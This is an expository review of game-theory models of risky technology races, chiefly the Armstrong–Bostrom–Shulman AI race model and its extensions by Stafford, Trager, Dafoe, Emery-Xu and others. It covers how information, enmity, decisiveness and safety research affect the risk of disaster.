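# International relations models of risky technology races after Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

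## The 2013 race model and what it assumes

A risky technology race is a competition to be first to build and use a powerful technology that could harm every competitor if the winner uses it carelessly. Theorists of such races study when rivals will use the technology before they know how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) opens with the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, calculated that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. The United States ran the test anyway, partly because it had feared a German bomb.

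Most of the large political science literature on arms races is about states accumulating more of the weapons they already have, where the main dangers are war and wasted money. In a race for a new technology, development itself can go wrong, and the competitors have considerable control over how likely that is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the resulting choice as a safety-performance tradeoff, because resources a state uses to make the technology safer are not available for improving its chance of winning.

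Three papers develop this idea. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the original model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They had teams of artificial intelligence (AI) developers in mind but noted that the model fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. In November 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a draft by Stafford and colleagues in which the competitors are states that can wait and learn. A year later Emery-Xu and colleagues published a version in which luck helps to decide the winner.

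### Teams, safety and payoffs

The 2013 model has n teams. Each team has a random capability x, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the technology first.

The winner then uses the technology, succeeding with probability s and otherwise causing a disaster that harms everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how bad a rival's victory is for the team. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

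The range of capability, μ, matters because safety can change a team's score by at most 1, while differences in capability can change it by as much as μ. When μ is large, capability mostly determines who wins and reducing safety gains little, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues work out what the teams will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each team, such that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. John Nash defined the idea in 1950, and it is the default way of solving a game in game theory. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium by each cutting safety a little in response to the others, until no team gains by cutting further. But in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues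 (2023) proved that no process of adjustment meeting a few minimal conditions leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Gradual cuts may well lead to one in this particular race, but Armstrong and colleagues do not model the steps towards it.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, changing only what the teams know about capability. Safety cannot go above 1 in any of the cases, so a formula result above 1 means complete safety.

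In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound, since real states usually have some understanding of how to build the technology they are pursuing.

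Because the teams are all in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the team gains ε × es/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

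s = μ/(en).

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's. More capable teams can afford more caution. They do not take so much that they throw away their lead, so the most capable team still wins. With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/μ, so cutting safety by ε costs it ε × x/μ. The cut also carries the team past any rival slightly more capable than itself. How many such rivals it passes depends on how fast safety rises with capability, a rate written s′: the chance of passing one is ε/((1 − s′)μ), and each pass is worth es. Setting gain equal to cost gives es = x(1 − s′), and the solution is s = x/(1 + e). For n teams the same reasoning gives

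s = x/(en − e + 1).

**Public information.** Every team knows every capability. Now only the capability gap between the leader and its nearest rival matters. Call that gap Δ. To win, the laggard has to make up the gap by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can therefore get at most s − Δ from overtaking, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when es is no more than Δ. The leader takes as much safety as it can without tempting the laggard, which is

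s = Δ/e.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recover this rule as a limiting case of their model. They also give the laggard's safety level, which is the leader's multiplied by 1 − e. The laggard is therefore always more reckless than the leader, but in the 2013 model this does no direct harm because the laggard never wins.

### Two worked races

Two examples with two teams show how much the information matters. In the first, enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and capabilities range from 0 to 2. In the second, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1. Disaster risk here means the probability that the race ends in disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

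| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Disaster risk at μ = 2, e = 1 | Disaster risk at μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | μ/(en) | 0 | 0 |
| Private information | x/(en − e + 1) | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Public information | Δ/e | 5/12 | 5/12 |

With no information, μ/(en) comes to exactly 1 in both races, so the teams take full precautions and there is no risk.

Under private information at full enmity, a team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 2, which averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and disaster risk is 1/3. Halving μ to 1 and e to 0.5 raises the risk to 5/9. The winner's average capability halves to 2/3, but the divisor falls only from 2 to 1.5, so average safety drops to 4/9. Even a team with the highest possible capability, which is certain to win, chooses a safety level of only 2/3, because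 with any more it could lose to a slightly less capable rival.

Under public information the two races are equally dangerous, because halving both numbers halves the typical gap and e, the gap a leader needs to be completely safe. The gap is larger than e a quarter of the time, and the leader then takes no risk. The rest of the time the leader's safety averages 4/9, so the overall risk of disaster is 3/4 × 5/9, or 5/12.

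So public information is more dangerous than private information in the race with full enmity, and less dangerous in the other. In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues give a simpler rule, that the danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas do not support this rule in general, and they acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer when both μ and e are low. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, the formulas imply that public information is safer than private information when μ is below 5/3 and more dangerous when μ is above it.

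Throughout the model, having no information is never worse than having some. Armstrong and colleagues present this as an information hazard, a term from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Here the harm arises because teams that learn where they stand have better reasons to cut corners, even if nobody obtains a secret recipe or stolen design.

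Private information is much safer than public information when skill matters a great deal. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. It can win only if all the other teams are weak too, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. A leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes risks when the second team is close behind, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 10, disaster risk is about 1.3% under private information and 9.7% under public information.

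Armstrong and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest that teams share more about their capabilities when μ and enmity (e) are both low, and keep them secret otherwise, though secrecy can also hinder the trust that agreements need. They also propose steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. These proposals are better supported, because in the model disaster risk never rises with μ or falls with e, whatever the teams know.

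### More competitors

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With no information, each team's chance of winning falls as rivals join, so it has less to lose by being careless, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same. With public information, having more teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. When μ = 2 and enmity is full, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 60% with no information and from 42% to 67% with public information.

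Adding teams can lower disaster risk only when teams have private information. Even then, going from two teams to five at μ = 2 and full enmity raises the risk from 33% to 67%. When skill matters more, at μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the same change lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%. Each team is less careful at any given capability, but only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is very unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting teams up, since that would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

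Later models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. But in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe once a firm succeeds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that more AI laboratories make each one race harder if their number does not affect the industry's total hazard at a given research effort. If every extra laboratory brings its own hazard, each may slow down, but total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated examples.

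The effect of adding a competitor depends largely on what it brings to the race. In the 2013 model, each new competitor's capability is drawn at random, which adds another chance of a highly skilled winner. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fragmentation divides resources that the industry already had. Whether an additional state in a real race would resemble the first case or the second is an empirical question that none of these models can settle.

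### The assumptions that later papers drop

Armstrong and colleagues knew their model was simplified, and they mention possible refinements, including less precise information about capability, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Three of their assumptions matter most for the models that followed.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the best-performing team always wins, however small its lead. This is why a small cut in safety can be so tempting in a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong because research involves luck. In their model, better performance only makes victory more likely, and a parameter they call decisiveness sets how much more.

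The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues justify this by definition, because a team that cut its precautions and reached a disastrous AI first would have won the race. The argument works better for a technology that someone builds once and that settles everything than for a weapon that several states test or deploy during the race. Both later papers consider races in which the eventual loser's choices also affect the danger.

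The 2013 model also doesn't let teams wait and learn. Each team chooses its safety level once, and can be safer only by giving up performance. A state that might understand the technology better next year can't wait until then to decide. Stafford and colleagues build their model around the option to wait.

Under these assumptions and public information, the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e until the capability gap Δ reaches e, and zero beyond that. If the two best teams are level, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. At a gap of half of e, the probability is one half. At every level of enmity, a closer race is therefore more dangerous, unless the leader is still far enough ahead to be completely safe. Stafford and colleagues find that a closer race can be safer when a capable laggard faces a bitter enemy.

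## Stafford, Trager and Dafoe: when a lagging state takes more risk

Stafford and colleagues give the lagging state a chance of winning, which it never has in the 2013 model. They also let both states wait and learn to use the technology more safely. The lagging state therefore has to choose between taking a risk on technology it barely understands and studying it further while its rival stays ahead. The November 2022 draft, which they marked as preliminary, appears to be the latest version.

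### The game

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, each state either waits or implements the technology, which means building a version of it and trying to use it to gain a strategic advantage. For instance, a state might mass-produce a new kind of autonomous drone and use it to threaten a rival. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 moves up a level with probability α, whether it waited or implemented.

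A state at level 2 can implement fully, using the most powerful version it can build, or partially, using a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has no weaker version to use, so it must implement fully or wait. A state at level 3 has complete mastery and can neither fail nor cause a disaster, and the danger ends once either state reaches this level.

Below level 3, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If it fails harmlessly, the race goes on. The probability of disaster is δ0 for full implementation and a smaller δ1 for partial implementation. The probability of a harmless failure is σ1 for a level-1 version of the technology and a smaller σ2 for a level-2 version. If both states implement in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and chance decides the order when the versions are equally powerful. A state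 that goes first and wins prevents its rival from causing a disaster. This gives the leader an extra reason to act when it expects the laggard to make a reckless attempt.

The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. These are the 2013 payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity (e) has the same meaning in both models. Here e is strictly between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

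Stafford and colleagues look for Nash equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and the rule depends only on current knowledge levels. When there are several, they report the one with the lowest disaster risk, so their results are best cases, and real rivals might settle on something worse. In their numerical tests, the safest and most dangerous equilibria differed most when each state would hold back only if it expected the other to do so.

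### When the laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues mainly compare a gap, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with a tie, where both states are at level 2. Which is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how well the less advanced technology works. They call the latter low-tech performance and measure it by 1 − σ1, the probability that an attempt with a level-1 version ends the race.

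When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, the laggard implements immediately because it badly wants to avoid losing and has a real chance of winning, but it can only build a version it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. When enmity is moderate or low-tech performance is poor, the laggard waits until it catches up, and a gap is no more dangerous than a tie. At very low enmity, neither state implements anything before mastering the technology, so there is no risk. The paper suggests, for example, that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might.

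Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases where partial implementation is safe enough, full implementation is moderately risky, and knowledge advances either very slowly or very quickly. Under these conditions, the gap is the more dangerous state of the race when enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, e(1 − σ1), exceeds a certain threshold.

### A worked race

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe map the safer state of the race for δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. Setting σ1 to 0.86 gives these probabilities for a single attempt:

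| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard at level 1, fully | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| State at level 2, partially | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| State at level 2, fully | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The laggard's attempt ends the race 14% of the time, and 11 of every 14 such endings are disasters, so an attempt that settles the race is worth about −0.79 to the laggard on average. If the laggard waits, moving up a level takes 100 periods on average, by which time the leader will almost certainly have won and the laggard will have received −e. The laggard therefore makes the attempt when enmity is above about 0.79.

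The paper shows which state of the race is safer but does not give the level of risk at these settings. Calculating it from the rules of the game gives the following results, where the last row lowers low-tech performance slightly by setting σ1 to 0.88:

| Enmity | Low-tech performance | What the laggard does | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | Gambles | 41% | 7% |
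| 0.5 | 14% | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 12% | Waits | 8% | 8% |

At e = 0.5, the leader implements partially while the laggard waits. About 7% (one in 14) of the leader's race-ending attempts are disasters. If the laggard catches up, it also implements partially, with the same odds. A second careful state ends the race sooner but hardly changes the chance of disaster.

At e = 0.9, a careful leader and a reckless laggard are equally likely to end the race in any period. One in 14 of the leader's race-ending attempts is a disaster, compared with 11 in 14 of the laggard's, so the average risk is 43%. The possibility that one of them masters the technology first lowers this to 41%. When the laggard catches up, it becomes as careful as the leader and the risk drops to 7%.

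In the last row, the laggard's attempts succeed 1% of the time instead of 3%, and it doesn't find the gamble worthwhile even though enmity is just as high. A small improvement in its technology could therefore raise disaster risk from 8% to 41%.

In this example, a gap is much more dangerous than a tie, except at moderate enmity, where the tie is riskier by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The tie is safe because partial implementation wins almost as often as full implementation. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a tie makes disaster certain because evenly matched rivals can neither wait nor choose a safer version that performs nearly as well.

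### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Making a technology safer can encourage states to use it more recklessly. Economists and safety researchers call this risk compensation, and seat belts and bicycle helmets are familiar examples. It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but in the model by Stafford and colleagues it can raise the overall risk above its original level.

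Their example has low enmity (e = 0.3), a gap between the states, and a 5% risk of disaster from partial implementation. Knowledge advances faster than in the worked race, and powerful versions work much better than weak ones. What the states do depends on how risky full implementation is:

- Above about 20%, both states wait while there is a gap. If the laggard catches up, they implement partially.
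- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader implements partially. If the laggard catches up, they implement fully.
- Below about 17%, both states implement fully throughout the race.

If researchers reduce the risk of full implementation from 22% to 16% and the other settings stay the same, the calculated risk that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to 17%. Further improvements reduce this risk, because the states are already using their most powerful versions and can't respond by becoming more reckless. But even if full implementation became as safe as partial implementation, the disaster risk would be about 5%, still higher than before the research began.

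The leader's behaviour depends on what it expects to happen later. When full implementation is very risky, the leader knows that the laggard will be careful if it catches up. Being caught then does the leader less harm, so it can wait for mastery. Once full implementation becomes safe enough to tempt tied states, the leader has a reason to try to win before the laggard catches up.

Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous overall but makes safety research more likely to help. If enmity in this example doubles to 0.6, the laggard doesn't stop implementing until the risk of full implementation reaches about 31%. Below that level, any improvement in safety lowers disaster risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they amount to a large one. They also suggest working on the safety of less powerful versions, so that states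 will choose those instead.

The case for a complete reversal is weaker than the case for partial risk compensation. States in the model have only a few versions to choose from, so a tiny change in safety can move them from waiting to a risky attempt. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a related model in which competitors choose from a continuous range of performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, found that safety improvements could raise total risk in this model too, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considered highly unlikely in practice.

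The kind of safety progress also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause while outside research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in their model, because a firm that pauses doesn't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. A safer version of a powerful weapon, by contrast, makes acting now more attractive. But even very fast safety research does not rule out a race if each firm expects the other to keep going.

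### How far the results extend

Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns when they change some of the rules. In one extension, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The leader then has no reason to act early to prevent its rival from causing a disaster, but the fear of losing still leads both states to cut corners. Such private harm can be large. During the Second World War, when the US military was rapidly adopting new aircraft, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

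Another extension removes the safe third level, so a state at level 3 faces the same risks as any other state using its most powerful version. A large gap is still more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high. With three states, a three-way tie is safest when both are high. A single leader with two laggards is safest when either is fairly low. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

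The model also leaves out some important choices. Research advances at a fixed pace and costs nothing, so a state can't spend more to catch up or quit because the race has become too expensive. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note that a state facing ruinous costs might implement a dangerous technology just to end the race, though they expect this to be rare. In their model, the race can end at any time, even when one state is far behind. If it ended only when the laggard gave up, they would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point. The model also assumes that both states always know exactly how advanced the other is, an assumption Emery-Xu, Park and Trager do not always make.

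Taken literally, the results suggest that other countries could make a race safer by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general policy, because helping a laggard that is too weak to gamble may first make it strong enough to do so, as the worked race shows. They think it may be better to reduce enmity by building institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both states from deploying the technology. They see the model mainly as a way to identify dangerous moments in a race.

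### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also bargain with the laggard. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up pursuing the most powerful kind. They named the paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

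In this model, two states can pay for research that produces useful AI discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. The states can make a deal in which only the leader does research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to acting without an agreement. While the deal holds, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

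In one numerical example, the deal holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when the stakes of transformative AI are high and ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep doing research however far behind it was. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, any large enough gap prevents a race, and if they are worth too much, no gap does.

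High stakes help the two sides reach a deal because they make the leader willing to give something up for certainty. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in the same example from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would not offer one.

Sharing knowledge can keep the laggard from racing in cases where paying it money would not. If the leader pays, its lead keeps growing until it has no reason to continue paying. The laggard can foresee this and may start racing before it falls too far behind. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. In some settings, the deal holds even when the leader can't detect secret research, for instance because accidents would be so harmful that the laggard prefers not to research in secret.

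Stafford and Trager point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real case. The first American and Soviet draft focused on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, demanded civilian nuclear technology in return, and the final text of 1968 promised to share it. This supports the idea that leaders make concessions to laggards who are close behind. The evidence that sharing produced restraint is mixed. Some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to more weapons programmes, although one also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a programme. The nuclear powers had also already won their race, whereas the leader in the model is still trying to win.

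The deal requires the laggard to stay behind, so it would collapse if the laggard caught up fully, which makes some races safer in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A gap can also make a mutual pause harder to agree on. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win. Near parity, both are strongly tempted to race. As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard becomes less willing. When the winner takes everything and a small lead usually decides the race, their formulas imply that a mutual pause between equals can hold once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state is far behind, a catastrophe must be about 4.2 times as bad for that state to keep to the pause.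 Unlike the weak laggard in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, this laggard doesn't hold back when its chances are poor. Only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so a state that is almost sure to lose risks very little by racing.

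## Emery-Xu, Park and Trager: what states know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same three information cases as the 2013 model but change one assumption, so that better performance makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online in November 2023 and in print in 2024.

### How luck enters the race

Two states compete, and each one's performance k is its score from the 2013 model, x − s. State i beats state j with probability

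Pr(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. Only the difference in performance matters. If one state performs better by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 62% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 20. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss.

Economists often use formulas like this for research races, because a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a new version of an existing one. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, and the model reduces to the 2013 one.

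### Why decisive races are more dangerous

The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see when two states know that they are equally capable. Each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, as in the 2013 model, so the state gains mεes/4. The cut also costs it ε/2 in extra risk of disaster. Gain and cost balance at

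s = 2/(me).

With enmity at 0.9, both states take full precautions until m reaches about 2.2, because cutting corners gains them very little when luck decides most of the outcome. Their safety then falls to 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10, and approaches zero as m grows.

If the states differ in capability and both know it, there is no simple formula for their safety except in the limit, where the leader's safety is again Δ/e. With e = 0.9, a gap of 0.3 then gives the leader a safety level of one third and the laggard one thirtieth. For lower values of m, the equilibrium has to come from a numerical calculation. This table gives results for e = 0.9:

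| Capability gap | Leader's safety at m = 5 | Laggard's safety at m = 5 | Leader's chance of winning at m = 5 | Disaster risk at m = 5 | Disaster risk in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 63% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 79% | 15% | 0% |

Luck makes close races safer but lopsided ones somewhat more dangerous. At a gap of 0.9, the leader takes almost full precautions, but the laggard takes few and wins about one race in five.

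The other two information cases do have formulas. If neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose

s = μ/(2eQ), up to a maximum of 1.

Q is the probability that a state's capability, after adding a random amount for luck, still lies between 0 and μ. Q rises from 0 to 1 as m grows, so safety falls until it reaches the 2013 value of μ/(2e).

If each state knows only its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues give its safety as

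s(x) = ∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ, up to a maximum of 1,

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x, and F(c) is the probability that a rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. More capable states choose more safety. In the limit F(x) is x/μ, and the formula becomes the 2013 result for two teams, x/(1 + e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that when states have either no information or private information, risk always rises with decisiveness, m, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit of large m than when m is close to zero. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once m passes 20.

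### Does it help to know the gap?

Learning a rival's capability can make a state more or less careful. If two states learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful with less risk of losing the race. If they learn that they are close, each has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Whether public information is safer than private information therefore depends on which effect is larger.

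Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the cases in a simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Having no information is safest throughout. Private information is the most dangerous when m is below about 6, and public information is the most dangerous above that. They conclude that openness about capabilities is riskier only in highly decisive races, so the 2013 paper's warning about sharing information applies to fewer races than it seemed.

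Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain this by how quickly states respond to luck. Under public information, evenly matched rivals gain much less by cutting corners when luck plays a slightly larger part in who wins, so the most dangerous races quickly become safer. Under private information, the gap between winner and loser is typically larger, so a little luck rarely changes who wins and states have less reason to change their behaviour.

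This comparison is flawed because the paper handles luck differently in the two cases. Under public information, luck acts on performance, as the formula for winning requires. The private-information formula instead adds luck to the rival's capability, before subtracting the safety that the rival chooses. This matters because more capable states also take more precautions, so states differ less in performance than in capability. In the limit at e = 0.9, two states that differ by 0.5 in capability differ by only about 0.24 in performance. Luck should therefore let the less capable state win more often than the private-information formula implies.

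As a result, the formula does not describe an equilibrium of the game at moderate values of m. At m = 4, for example, it gives a state with the highest possible capability a safety level of 0.91. If its rival follows the formula too, that state would do better by taking full precautions. Solving the private case again, with luck acting on performance, gives the approximate figures in the fourth column:

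| Decisiveness | No information | Private information, paper's formula | Private information, recalculated | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 39% | 47% |
| In the limit | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Under the paper's formula, whether private or public information is safer changes between m = 4 and m = 7, but under the recalculated figures private information is safer at both values. The recalculation doesn't affect the limit, where the 2013 formulas give private and public information almost exactly the same level of safety.

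So the paper's example race does not establish that openness becomes the safer condition as luck matters more, though this might still hold for other values of μ and e. In the recalculated figures, decisiveness still raises risk and no information is still the safest condition.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also make a slip in their condition for public information to be riskier than private information in the limit. It contains a cube where the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a square. When μ is at least 1 + e, the correct condition is μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e).

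### When the loser's safety also counts

If states run several dangerous tests during a race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with rockets, the eventual loser can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore model overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. They consider values of γ from 1, which is the basic model, down to 0.5, where both states' safety counts equally.

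Risk rises as the loser's precautions matter more. The no-information case multiplies the basic model's safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), before applying the maximum of 1. The first term is the value of a state's precautions when it wins. The second is their value when it loses, which is small if enmity is high because the state then gets little from its rival's success. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces safety in the limit from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises disaster risk from 20% to 56%.

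This is a public-good problem because a state that takes precautions bears all of the lost performance but shares the benefit with a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a similar pattern in air pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions much further than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. They attribute the difference to states keeping a larger share of the benefit when they cut sulphur.

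Giving more weight to the loser's choices also lowers average safety, because the loser is usually the less capable state, which tends to take fewer precautions. In simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, risk rises in all three information cases as the loser's share grows.

Whose behaviour policy needs to change depends on whether the loser can also cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, persuading the likely winner to be careful may be enough. If the loser can too, a laggard's recklessness can still harm a careful leader, and it also weakens the leader's reasons for caution.

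### Enmity and regime type

Enmity is more dangerous in a decisive race. The basic model implies that both states take full precautions whenever enmity e is at most 1/m, whatever they know about each other. At m = 5, enmity up to 0.2 creates no risk. The safe range ends at 0.05 when m = 20 and disappears as m goes to infinity. In that limit, with public information and μ = 0.72, enmity of 0.2 produces a 25% risk.

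Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the loser's contribution strengthens this interaction. When the race is decisive and both states' safety matters about equally, disaster risk can approach its maximum even at low enmity.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also distinguish two reasons enmity might be high. The states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would badly damage a state's security. Bitter rivals developing a slightly better fighter jet might therefore have low enmity in the model's sense, since neither loses much by coming second. Either reducing hostility or limiting the winner's gains would make the race safer.

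The last extension lets states differ in how much they would suffer from a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that expected safety rises or stays the same as the average harm from a disaster increases. They infer that if democracies are more averse to disasters than autocracies, races with more autocracies are more dangerous. This includes races between a democracy and an autocracy, because the democracy reduces its own safety in response to its rival's corner-cutting.

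This result depends mostly on the assumption about democracies, which rests on research suggesting that they take more care to avoid casualties in war. The model does not test whether they take similar care with new technologies. It also treats a state's aversion to disaster as unrelated to its capability. Democracies tend to be richer, which might make them more capable, although Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this link may not hold among the states that actually enter a race. The proof supports the more general conclusion that anything that makes a disaster worse for the competitors makes them more careful.

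### Hidden progress in a continuing race

In the models so far, information affects what a state thinks of its chances. Information can also let a state check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this second role for future work, because in their model each state chooses once and cannot respond to the other's choice.

Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper models a continuing race between two profit-seeking firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and the safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g, below 1. While the more advanced firm is above that level, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β.

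The firms can either race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing together no faster than safety does. What they do depends on the hazard rate, which measures how quickly a disaster tends to arrive once capability passes the safe level. In the simplest version this rate is constant:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger.
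- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pacing or racing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed regardless of the circumstances is not.

These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay. A firm's new capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor danger, until the firm deploys them. In the middle range, the firms sustain pacing because each threatens to race from then on if it sees that the other has sped up. With a delay of length L, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing, but it cannot catch up.

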